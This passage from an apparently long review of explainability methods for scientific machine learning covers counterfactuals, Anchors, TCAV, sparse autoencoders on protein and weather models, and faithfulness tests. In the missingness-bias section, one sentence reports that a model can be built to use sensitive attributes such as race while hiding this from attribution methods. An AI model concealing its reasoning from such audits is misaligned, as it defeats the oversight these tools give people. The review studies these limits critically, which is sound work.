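Wellawatte and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. For one molecule that the model predicted would stay out, the counterfactuals either lacked its carboxylic acid group or had an alcohol and longer carbon chains instead. They concluded that the acid keeps the molecule out of the brain, but the counterfactuals only show why the model predicts that it stays out. The conclusion is chemically sound, since such acids usually carry a charge in the blood and charged molecules cross membranes poorly. But if the model had relied on a spurious pattern, MMACE would have presented it in the same way.

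A prediction usually has many counterfactuals. The earlier function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₁ outputs 8 at (2, 3). If any output above 4 counts as "high", the output stops being high when x₁ is lowered from 2 to 1 or x₂ from 3 to 1, since either change brings it down to 4. The units of the two features determine which change is smaller.

Chemists have far more counterfactuals to choose from. *Generation of Molecular Counterfactuals for Explainable Machine Learning Based on Core-Substituent Recombination* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2024) combines the cores of known compounds with a library of side groups, which typically yields large numbers of them. In one case, a model correctly predicted that a compound blocks VEGFR2, which belongs to the kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. Replacing one part of the compound with either of two other groups changed the predicted target to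 a different kinase, and a laboratory could test both replacements.

The rule for choosing among the candidates also matters. MMACE prioritizes the most similar molecules, while *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a procedure that generates every possible small modification and presents the ten that change the prediction most. Both rules give true statements about the model, but they could lead a chemist to different conclusions about the same molecule. A paper that shows only one counterfactual should therefore give the rule used to choose it.

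Some counterfactuals are molecules that can't exist. Every SELFIES string describes a molecule in which each atom has a permissible number of bonds, but that doesn't make the molecule stable. Some of MMACE's variants contain positively charged carbon atoms or unusual rings. Wellawatte and colleagues suggest removing most charged atoms and rarer elements from the SELFIES alphabet, or taking candidates only from PubChem, a public database of known compounds. *MPGE* (2026) instead includes validity in its definition of a counterfactual, so an invalid molecule doesn't count however close it is to the original.

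More realistic counterfactuals can be less similar to the original molecule. In a comparison in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (2025), MMACE produced the most similar and most diverse molecules, but a method that replaces selected fragments produced the easiest to synthesise. Without a constraint on realism, the search tends to produce molecules unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions mean little. *GCFX* (2026) reports that a rival method, CLEAR, often flipped the prediction with nonsensical molecular fragments.

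The search can also fail. According to *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), the D4Explainer method flipped the prediction for only 29% of the molecules in one benchmark. Another method, C2Explainer, succeeded for 98% of the molecules in a different benchmark, but for only 69% when explaining a different classifier on the same data. So a method's success rate on one model may not hold for another.

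### Rules that hold a prediction in place

A rule instead states what has to stay the same for the prediction to stay the same. In the college example, the rule "If she is an honours student, the prediction is 1" always holds, because the decision tree predicts one activity for every honours student. The SHAP score for honours status can still be zero.

*Anchors*, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for such rules in any black box. It judges them by two numbers:

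precision = share of the inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction

coverage = share of all inputs that satisfy the rule

If all 12 kinds of student are equally common, the honours rule has 100% precision and 50% coverage. The rule "if she studies sciences" has only 50% precision, because the tree predicts 0 for half of the science students. Requiring both conditions raises precision to 100% but reduces coverage to 17%, so the honours rule is the best of the three.

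The search starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, each taken from the input being explained. For each candidate rule, it generates altered inputs that satisfy the conditions, runs the model on them and estimates the rule's precision. It extends the most promising candidates until at least one reaches a threshold set by the user, often 95%, and then prefers the rule with the widest coverage. The precision is only an estimate, because it comes from a sample, and it depends on how the method alters the inputs. *Scaffold and SAR studies on c-MET inhibitors using machine learning approaches* used a threshold of 80%, so up to a fifth of the cases that satisfy such a rule may get a different prediction.

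*DECODE* applies Anchors to T cell receptors, the proteins immune cells use to recognise their targets. Each rule lists the amino acids at one or more positions in the receptor that together lead the model to predict binding or no binding. An immunologist can read a rule quickly, but finding each one took 15 minutes to 3 hours on one processor. Looser settings cut this to 2 to 30 minutes but gave worse rules.

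In chemistry, an ordinary Anchors rule may combine features that make no sense together. Lamens and Bajorath's variant, *MolAnchor*, first cuts the molecule into fragments at bonds that a chemist might form to make it. It then tests single fragments, followed by combinations, to find the smallest set whose presence determines the prediction. A molecule with five fragments has only 31 combinations to test, whereas the usual numerical description of a molecule can have thousands of features.

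*Rationalizing Predictions of Isoform-Selective Phosphoinositide 3-Kinase Inhibitors Using MolAnchor Analysis* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) tests MolAnchor on drugs that block one version of the enzyme PI3K but not its close relatives. MolAnchor found decisive fragments for nearly all correctly predicted drugs, and a single fragment was usually enough. Two of the most common fragments are directly involved in making the drugs selective. That is encouraging, but it confirms the chemistry of only two fragments, and the analysis covered predictions already known to be right.

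### Explanations in terms of concepts

An eye doctor can make more sense of a concept such as "bleeding in the retina" than of individual pixels. *TCAV* ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a network is to such a concept. The user defines the concept with examples, such as retinal images that show bleeding, and adds random images for comparison. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activity in one of its internal layers. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart by this activity. The concept's vector, v, is the direction that leads most directly from the random images to the concept.

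For each new image, TCAV computes

sensitivity to the concept = (gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activity) · v

Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so nudging the activity towards "bleeding" would raise the score for severe disease. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which the sensitivity is positive. If it is positive for 80 of 100 images of severe disease, the TCAV score is 0.8. The user repeats the procedure with other random images to check that a meaningless direction wouldn't give a similar score.

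Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the severe grade, the network was sensitive to signs doctors also use. For the mild grade, it was sensitive to a sign doctors associate with the moderate grade, which may be why it often graded mild cases as moderate.

TCAV works only for concepts that somebody thought to test, a limitation that sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome. It also depends on the choice of examples. If all the images with bleeding came from the same camera, v might capture the camera's characteristics instead of bleeding. Because the score counts only whether each sensitivity is positive, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets a perfect score.

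*Concept bottleneck models* are built to predict concepts from the image first, and then to predict the answer from those concepts alone. In 2020, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues trained one on knee X-rays. It predicted signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then used them to grade the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the model has missed a bone spur, she can correct that prediction and get a new grade. TCAV doesn't allow this kind of correction, because an ordinary network doesn't have to use the concept to make its prediction.

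This approach requires somebody to label every concept in the training images, and it loses any useful information that the concepts leave out. The first part of the model also remains a black box, so a radiologist can see that the model has found a bone spur but not what in the image it identified as one.

### Using a readable model from the start

A *generalised additive model* is an extension of the straight line. It replaces each coefficient with a curve:

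prediction = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The computer learns the curves from the data, and a person can plot them all. In a model of school grades, the curve for absences might be flat up to ten days and then fall. The form can't represent x₁x₂ + x₁, where the effect of one feature depends on the other, so a version called the *explainable boosting machine* adds terms for selected pairs of features. These terms are easy to draw as heat maps.

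The Lamarr Institute's *Insights from the AAAI XAI4Sci Explainable Machine Learning for Sciences Workshop* reports that Peter Stella recommended explainable boosting machines for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis is comparatively rare, so a model can easily learn a spurious pattern from a handful of patients. In an additive model, such a pattern may show up as an odd bump in a curve. The user can smooth it out without retraining the model, but she has to be sure that the bump doesn't reflect a real effect.

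Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user generally can't tell which. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for tables of data whose columns already mean something.

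The first part of this argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which replace the complicated model with a simple one. It is weaker against Shapley values and counterfactuals, which aren't meant to reproduce the model and can be exactly right about the one question each answers, although people may still read too much into them.

The usual reply to the second part is that interpretable models can lose accuracy on images and sequences. An additive model has one curve for each pixel, but a tumour can appear anywhere in the picture, so the brightness of a particular pixel is almost no help in detecting it. A single base in a stretch of DNA is similarly uninformative. Neural networks do well on such data because they learn to combine the raw inputs into useful features, but these combinations are hard to interpret.

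At the workshop, Rudin described a black box that could predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from mammograms, though nobody knew what information it used. While experimenting with it, Rudin's team found, somewhat by accident, that differences between the left and right breast predicted risk very well. They built an interpretable model around these differences, and it performed about as well as the black box. This shows that an image model can be both interpretable and accurate, at least when a single simple pattern carries most of the information. The example also supports studying black boxes, since that is how the team found the pattern.

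### From a neural network to Newton's law

*Symbolic regression* searches for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. One common approach starts with random formulas, changes them piece by piece, for instance by replacing a plus with a times, and keeps those that have a small error and few symbols. Given enough inputs and outputs of the function above, it might return x₁x₂ + x₁ or the equivalent x₁(x₂ + 1). The search is slow because there are so many possible formulas, since even ten symbols can form ten trillion strings of length 13.

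Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, got around this by training a neural network first. Their data were the movements of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from 1980 to 2013, in 30-minute steps. They trained the network on the first 30 years and checked the results on the last three.

The network treats each of the 465 pairs of bodies separately. For each pair, it takes the displacement from one body to the other and computes three numbers that play the role of a force. The acceleration of a body then follows from

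accelerationᵢ = (sum of the forces on body i) / vᵢ

where vᵢ is an adjustable number that belongs to that body and never changes over time. Training adjusted the network and all the vᵢ together until the accelerations matched the data. Nobody had told the computer the masses of the planets and moons, but the vᵢ ended up within 9.1% of them on average.

The researchers then took 500 examples of what the network computed for a pair of bodies and ran symbolic regression on those. Of more than a hundred million candidate formulas, this one had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity:

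**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

Here **r** is the displacement and r is its length, so the force falls with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law of gravitation. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell to 1.6%. Orbits computed with the network strayed from the true ones after several months, while those computed with the formula and the new masses were as accurate over three years as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

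The formula is readable and describes the solar system more accurately than the network does, though it isn't a perfectly faithful explanation of the network. An astronomer would prefer the accuracy to perfect faithfulness.

A lot was in place before the search began, however:

- Dividing the force by vᵢ is Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration.
- The network computed one force per pair and gave the other body the same force in the opposite direction, which is Newton's third law.
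- The forces on a body simply add up.
- The network saw only relative positions, so the law couldn't depend on where in space the bodies are. Random rotations of the data taught it that direction doesn't matter either.
- The researchers chose spherical coordinates and a logarithmic scale for distances, gave the symbolic regression the distance r as an extra input, and allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

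Only the force's dependence on the masses and the distance was left to find. Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only with such assumptions. The data also came from NASA's Horizons system, which computes positions from a gravitational model of the solar system fitted to observations, so they already reflected the law. The result is good evidence that the method can recover a law of this form from clean data. Finding an unknown law, where nobody knows which assumptions to build in, would be a much harder test.

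### Language models that write scientific models

Symbolic regression works best for short formulas, but many scientific models are programs with hundreds of lines, in which each part represents something in the real system, such as a hormone or a channel in a cell membrane. Language models can now write such programs. Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), a November essay by Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, sets out a three-step programme for using AI to constrain, build and interpret scientific models. The three writers receive support from Anthropic's science grant programme.

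They had already published a method for the building step with two colleagues. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, describe ModelSMC, which keeps a whole population of candidate programs. In each round, a language model reads some of the programs, along with comments on how well they fit the data, and writes revised versions. Each program m then gets a weight:

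weight of m ∝ ∫ p(θ) × p(x | m, θ) dθ

Each program is weighted by the probability it gives the real data x, averaged over all plausible settings θ of its parameters. A program that fits only with very particular settings gets a low weight. Programs with high weights multiply in the next round, while those with low weights tend to disappear.

In one test, the researchers replaced the part of a published kidney potassium simulator that represents the hormone aldosterone with a constant. They then used ModelSMC to find the missing mechanism from measurements from four diets at five points in time. In every run, ModelSMC gave nearly all the weight to feedback mechanisms that closely resembled the original. This is impressive with so little data, but the simulator dates from 2022, so it may have been in the language model's training data. The original mechanism was also just an empirical fit,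 so matching it doesn't prove that kidneys work this way.

In another test, ModelSMC improved a standard model of how nerve cells fire, using recordings from ten real cells. Extensions with a slow potassium current ranked first in 9 of 10 runs, often together with a second new channel. The data weren't enough to determine which second channel to add. A method that returns only one program would have hidden this ambiguity.

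Keeping a population of programs didn't improve the fit, though. On all three test problems in the paper, a simpler version that repeatedly revised a single program had a better median score than the full method, although Wahl and colleagues call the results comparable. The reason to use ModelSMC is therefore what it shows about the alternatives.

*Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics* (Druga, 2026) describes similar work with AutoSim, in which AI agents write simulation programs, run them and revise them against measurements. AutoSim had the lowest median error of the learned methods on 9 of 20 physical datasets. In the three programs checked by hand, the physical terms could be identified. But readable code was not enough for the 13 scientists Druga interviewed to trust such a model. They also wanted to check that it was physically plausible, track changes between versions and test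 it on independent data.

Their caution is justified because a readable program can still describe the wrong mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that in the complex datasets where machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms produce practically the same observations. A good fit can't show which mechanism is right, and neither can a coherent explanation, which language models are very good at producing. More data of the same kind won't help, but a well-chosen experiment might. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) therefore combines programs written by a language model with a statistical procedure for choosing the next experiment.

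## What can be read from the internal parts of a scientific model?

A neural network computes many intermediate values, called *activations*, between its input and its prediction. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, covers the globe with 40,962 points and computes 512 activations for each point in each of its 16 layers. Most of the methods described so far explain a prediction in terms of its inputs. Researchers use attention maps, linear probes and sparse autoencoders to try to find out what the activations represent.

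### Attention maps

Many models of text, proteins and DNA use *attention* to combine information from different positions in a sequence. In a protein language model, each position holds one amino acid, and the model learns by predicting amino acids that the training procedure has hidden. Attention updates the content of position i as follows:

new content of position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from position j, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. An attention map is a plot of these weights. It looks like an explanation and takes no extra computation.

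But a position's contribution depends on its value, vⱼ, as well as its weight. Suppose position 1 has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, while position 2 has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Position 1 gets nine times as much attention but adds only 0.09 to the result, while position 2 adds 0.5. Later layers may also make little use of the result. And after the first layer, each position contains information from other positions, so a high weight on position 40 doesn't necessarily mean that the 40th amino acid matters.

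In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could often give a text classifier very different attention weights and get almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had picked the weights separately for each text, and that a model has less freedom when it must learn the weights from data. Their reply reasonably defends the view that attention carries some information, but it doesn't show that a high weight measures influence on the prediction.

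Attention maps of protein models contain information about protein structure. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites studies in which these maps predicted which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein, although the models had trained only on sequences. It adds that earlier work had not established a causal link between such internal mechanisms and the models' predictions. For DNA models, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues warn in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) that attention maps for individual sequences are often noisy.

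### Linear probes

A *linear probe* tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. It is a linear classifier like the one in TCAV, trained to predict a known property of the input, such as whether a protein withstands heat, from the activations h:

probability of the property = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The network stays unchanged. If the probe also works on new proteins, the layer contains information about heat resistance that a weighted sum can extract.

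A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. A probe might recover a student's age from the network that predicts mathematics grades because age was an input, even if the later layers cancel it out. To find out whether the network uses age, the researcher has to change the activations that encode it and see whether the prediction changes. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Even random weights preserve much of the input, so a probe's score means little until someone has tried the same probe on an untrained network.

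### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like TCAV, a probe finds only the concepts that researchers thought to look for. Researchers can instead inspect neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, called a direction.

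A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover these directions without any labels. Its *encoder* turns the activations x into a much longer list z, and its *decoder* rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each zⱼ is the activity of one part, and dⱼ is that part's direction. (Researchers usually call the parts "features", a word reserved here for a model's inputs.) Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise

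‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises activity, so that few parts are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly without making them any easier to interpret.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so training favours using the third direction alone. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with a rule called *TopK*, which keeps the k largest activities and sets the others to zero.

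The parts come without names. To label one, researchers look at the inputs for which it is most active, or compare its activity with existing annotations using the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the part's active places that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated places where the part is active. A perfect match scores 1. A language model can also write a label from examples, and researchers can check the label by having the language model use it to predict the part's activity on new inputs.

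A label describes when a part is active, which is a correlation. To test what the part does, researchers change its activity and let the network finish its computation:

new x = x + (new zⱼ − old zⱼ) dⱼ

In the example, halving the third part's activity from 5 to 2.5 changes (3, 4) to (1.5, 2). Setting the activity to zero is called *ablation*, and raising or lowering it to influence the output is called *steering*.

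### Proteins and genomes

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. It split the 320 neurons in each of the model's six layers into 10,240 parts, then compared the parts with 433 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database. Up to 2,548 parts per layer had an F1 score above 0.5 for some annotation, and together they covered up to 143 annotations. Up to 46 single neurons per layer passed the same threshold, and they covered up to 15 annotations.

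The difference is smaller than it looks, because there are 32 times as many parts as neurons. The matches rise from 14% of the neurons to 25% of the parts. The scoring is also generous. In tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, one part is active at just two positions in an annotated region hundreds of amino acids long. Its ordinary recall is 0.011, but Simon and Zou count a region as found if the part is active anywhere in it, which raises recall to 1. This keeps specific parts from scoring low, but a part labelled with a whole region may respond to only a small piece of it.

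Nearly all of this evidence is correlation with annotations. The exception is an intervention by Simon and Zou on a simple pattern in collagen-like proteins, where every third amino acid is glycine. When they increased the activity of three parts associated with this pattern at one glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Parts that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them.

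Most parts matched no annotation, so Simon and Zou had the language model Claude label a sample of 1,200. Claude then used these labels to predict the parts' activity in new proteins, and its predictions had a median correlation of 0.72 with the actual activity.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ESM-2's activations for the InterProt project, then trained linear probes on the resulting parts. These probes predicted properties such as a protein's melting temperature about as well as probes on the original activations, and some heavily weighted parts matched known causes of heat resistance. This evidence is also correlational, and it shows what can be learned about proteins from the activations rather than how ESM-2 makes its own predictions.

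Adams and colleagues also steered parts that are specific to one family of proteins. The resulting sequences changed least at the positions that evolution has conserved. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model retains what it learned about the family, but its predictions may simply be most confident at those positions, which would then stay the same under any disturbance. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* reports a more practical intervention: steering a protein model raised the predicted activity of the enzymes it generated, though this activity was not measured in the laboratory.

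Researchers have also trained a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a language model of DNA, and found a part associated with prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, includes an independent test of this part. The part clearly marked the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a neural-network classifier based on Evo 2. That is respectable for a single part that nobody trained to find prophages, but this correlation doesn't show that Evo 2 relies on the part.

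### Weather models

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 parts on GraphCast's eighth layer. At most 32 parts could be active at any point on the globe. They compared the parts with maps where people had marked extreme weather. The best part for tropical cyclones had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The advantage was much smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because a single neuron already scored 0.30. No part scored above 0.1 for blocking, where a stalled pressure system holds the weather in place.

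Two other parts follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no ice data. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation here. A part that responded to cold surfaces might follow the ice just as well.

They did intervene on the cyclone part, multiplying its activity by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 at every step of ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida (2021). The storm became stronger when they raised the activity and weaker when they lowered it. At 1.5 the storm grew out of control, but with smaller changes it kept roughly the same path and its winds stayed in balance with its pressure.

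Cheon (2026) argues in *Beyond Linear Superposition* that the ReLU in the encoder is too simple for weather, which often involves thresholds, and replaces it with a separate learned curve for each part. On a weather model called SONNY, 975 of the 1,024 parts were in use, compared with 566 for an ordinary autoencoder. These counts are hard to compare because they rely on different definitions of "in use". The ordinary autoencoder also rebuilt the activations slightly better.

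One of the parts Cheon identified was most active during the European heatwave of June 2019. Steering it raised the average forecast temperature over Europe by up to 1.42°C. There is no comparison with steering in other directions, so it is unclear how much of this effect is specific to the part. Cheon also writes in the abstract that steering confirmed a part that tracks typhoons, but the experiments steer only the heatwave part.

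Gu and Last (2026) did include such comparisons in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. They tested two internal parts of GraphCast, one associated with convection and the other with rotating air near the surface, on seven rapidly strengthening cyclones. Resetting either part to its normal level for days without storms weakened the predicted cyclones. The predicted fall in central pressure shrank by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the convection part and 3.0 hPa for the rotation part. For unrelated parts that are active about equally often, the median was below 0.1 hPa. This is some of the best evidence so far that a weather model uses parts with a recognisable physical association.

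Using the parts to improve forecasts was less successful. GraphCast underestimates how much such cyclones strengthen, so Gu and Last amplified the parts. Amplifying the convection part reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51%, but only when they chose the best setting for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. Amplifying the rotation part instead reduced the error to 2.5 hPa. But correcting each forecast by GraphCast's average error on the other storms, which requires no knowledge of the network's internal parts, reduced it to 2.3 hPa.

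### Do the parts belong to the model or to the method?

A sparse autoencoder may *split* one concept over several parts. Adams and colleagues found separate parts for the beginnings of helices, a common shape in proteins, for buried helices and for helices of a certain length, rather than a single part for all helices. In GraphCast, the largest autoencoders were worse than smaller ones at finding cyclones with a single part. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that the largest ones had separate parts for cyclones in different regions.

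*Absorption* is harder to notice. A model might have one part for helices in general and another for a helix found only in one family of enzymes. Because training rewards having few active parts, the general part may stay off whenever the specific one is on, so its "helix" label has an unstated exception. Nagai and colleagues report that parts of genomic models often capture fragments or mixtures of signals, and that their labels usually rest on indirect evidence. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduces the mixing by using annotations during training. The resulting parts match known biology better, but the method is presumably less useful for finding anything missing from the annotations.

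The parts also depend on the *seed*, the random numbers that training starts from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a part had a close match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most parts reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing the unstable parts damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

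Together, the unstable parts covered similar sets of directions each time, so they weren't pure noise. With two neurons, for instance, one autoencoder might find the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). None of these directions match, but both pairs span the same plane.

Results for GraphCast are similar. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, trained autoencoders with five seeds on each of its 16 layers and compared the resulting parts with 205 cyclones. In the eighth layer, the median F1 score of the best part for a cyclone's position ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, depending on the seed. The overall organisation varied less between seeds. Several parts carried information about position, and some of them also followed the pressure pattern. From the eighth layer onwards, the best part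 matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, as one might expect in a model that predicts six hours ahead. These findings are correlations, and the researchers say that only an intervention could show whether GraphCast uses these parts.

Sparse autoencoders can find meaningful-looking parts even in networks with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which such networks still produced plausible automatic labels. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a protein model in which GPT-5 agents labelled all 16,384 parts. The result from random networks is a reason for caution about these labels, because labelling every part doesn't show that every part means something.

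The best way to check whether these parts reflect what a model has learned is to run the same analysis on a scrambled or untrained network. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, no parts matched the Swiss-Prot annotations, though hundreds still matched individual amino acids. An untrained GraphCast also yielded parts with daily and seasonal cycles, so finding such a cycle is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

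A part can also affect a model's predictions without having any physical meaning. MacMillan and Ouellette found parts tied to fixed points of GraphCast's internal grid, whatever the weather, and called them spurious. When Gu and Last switched one of them off, the error in a two-day global forecast of the height of a pressure surface rose by 19%. Switching off another part that covers a similar area had almost no effect. A meteorologist who studied only the parts with recognisable names would miss something the forecast depends on.

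## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model?

Scientists usually have nothing to compare an attribution with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if they already knew which features mattered to the model, they wouldn't need the method. By looking at a *saliency map*, an image in which each pixel is coloured by its score, they can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

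Researchers have come up with many indirect tests. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications with automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted them into 41 groups, and found no agreed standard for evaluation. The best-known tests of faithfulness change the input, the model or the training data and check whether the result fits the explanation.

### Removing features from the input

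A *deletion curve* tests a ranking of features. The researcher replaces the top feature with its baseline value, then the top two, and so on, and runs the model each time. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. A common score is the average drop over the first L steps, with k running from 0 to L:

average drop = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without its top k features)]

For the earlier function x₁x₂ + x₁ at (2, 3), removing x₁ first takes the output from 8 to 0, where it stays, so the average drop is (0 + 8 + 8)/3 = 5.3. Removing x₂ first takes it from 8 to 2 and then to 0, for an average of 4.7. A faithful ranking should therefore put x₁ first. An *insertion curve* instead starts from the baseline, often a blurred copy of the image, and restores the features in order, so the output should rise quickly. This test also puts x₁ first.

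These curves test only the order of the features. For this function, gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion gave the two features scores of (4, 2), (5, 3) and (8, 6). All three methods get the same mark because they all rank the first feature above the second.

Both curves also assume that replacing a feature only removes its information. Hooker and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly for images. They tested a network that correctly classified 76.7% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. The original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures. A steep deletion curve may likewise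 reflect how unusual the input is rather than how important the missing features are.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a medical example. Their network correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, its prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still in plain view. The errors on masked scans aren't random but lean consistently towards "healthy". This is called *missingness bias*, and researchers measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class c:

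bias = Σ q(c) × log(q(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) and q(c) are the shares of complete and masked inputs, respectively, that the model puts in class c. If the model finds tumours in 50% of complete scans but only 10% of masked ones, the bias is 0.37. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a random mask sometimes covers the tumour. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the shift persisted when they left the centre of the scan, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked.

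Missingness bias affects explanations as well as tests, because occlusion, LIME and SHAP all remove features to compute their scores. If the method and the test use the same black patches, an attribution may pass the test even if it only reflects how the network responds to black patches. The bias also makes deliberate manipulation possible. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can build a model that uses sensitive attributes such as race and hide this from these methods.

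There are several remedies. Researchers can fill the gaps with realistic content, train the model on masked inputs or change its architecture, but these options tend to be costly or to work only for certain models. Sridhar and colleagues instead leave the model alone and correct its raw class scores z:

corrected scores = Wz + b

The correction uses W and b, which are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. In tests on medical images, text and tables, the correction reduced the bias about as well as methods that need much more computation, and sometimes better.

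On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also did better after the correction on *sufficiency*, which measures how much confidence the model loses when given only the top features. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction was specifically meant to preserve predictions on masked scans. The explanations also describe the corrected model, which may not behave exactly like the original.

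### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. The researcher computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top 10% of pixels in each with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. She then repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%, training five networks each time. Because the new networks were trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information.

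They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. When they removed features without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones were left.

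On real photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Squaring the gradients before averaging them helped a lot, though Hooker and colleagues couldn't fully explain why.

A basic weakness of ROAR as a test of faithfulness is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the network that needs explaining. Suppose two features contain the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful attribution gives the first feature all the credit, but when ROAR removes it, the retrained network learns to use the second. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several steps, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can reveal a group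 of redundant features.

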